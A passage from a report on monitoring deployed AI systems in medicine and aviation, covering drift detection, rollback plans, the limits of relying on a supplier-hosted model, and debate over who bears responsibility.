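The right use of a tool can also change. At the 2024 FDA meeting, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego described software that looked for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. At first it influenced 20% of clinical decisions, but it lost relevance as other tests improved, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020. Comparing X-rays with the training data might not have revealed this, because the change was in the other tests doctors could use.

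Drift is much harder to monitor in free text. Dale Webster of Google told the same meeting that software can evaluate labels automatically, whereas people have to judge generated text, so large-scale monitoring is slow and expensive. Professionals' corrections can help to detect drift. In a study of 3,000 AI-generated radiology reports, 4.8% contained a clinically significant error before radiologists edited them. If that rate doubled, the next 500 reports should contain about 48 such errors instead of 24, and reviewers would soon notice. Version B would give too little advice in service for a similar comparison to reveal drift quickly, and a crew may not record why it ignored a recommendation.

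If an update goes wrong, the company may need to roll back to the previous version. The FDA suggests that a change control plan include criteria for rolling back. For example, the company might decide in advance to withdraw an update after one hazardous recommendation or three major ones. It then has to keep the old version ready to install and check that it still works with the current manuals and databases. A rollback will not help if the old version has the same fault, so the company also needs a way to switch the advice off.

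*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes making drift detection and oversight of retraining part of certification. It finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. An authority could approve the monitoring plan together with the product, as the FDA's advisers recommend for generative devices.

### When a supplier controls the model

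All of this is easier if the company has its own copy of the model. If version B sends its questions to a model on a supplier's servers, the company depends on what the supplier allows:

| Task | Company has its own copy | Supplier runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The company keeps the files and checks them | The supplier must keep the version available and unchanged |
| Regression tests | The company runs them before installing an update | The supplier must give notice and early access |
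| Shadow operation | The company runs both versions on recorded inputs | Both versions must be available at the same time |
| Drift monitoring | The company can rule out a change in the model | A change in the output could come from new situations or an unannounced update |
| Rollback | The company reinstalls the old files | The supplier must still run the old version |

The company can look for unannounced updates by sending the model the same questions every day. But the answers may vary with how busy the server is, so a different answer does not prove that the model has changed. The company would need to compare many answers, and a change that affects only rare failures could still go unnoticed.

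People disagree about who should be responsible. The FDA's 2024 advisers favoured sharing responsibility among manufacturers, health systems and professionals. Provider groups have since asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is strong when it comes to testing the model, since a small hospital cannot run thousands of cases after every update. But a device maker that rents its language model from another company may have little more access to the model than the hospital does.

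A contract with the supplier can fill some of the gaps. It should require notice of every change and keep the old version available long enough for a new approval. If the supplier retires a model with six months' notice and approval of its replacement takes a year, the assistant will be out of service for six months. For aircraft, the company would do better to buy a copy of the model and install it on board, which also keeps the assistant working without a data connection.
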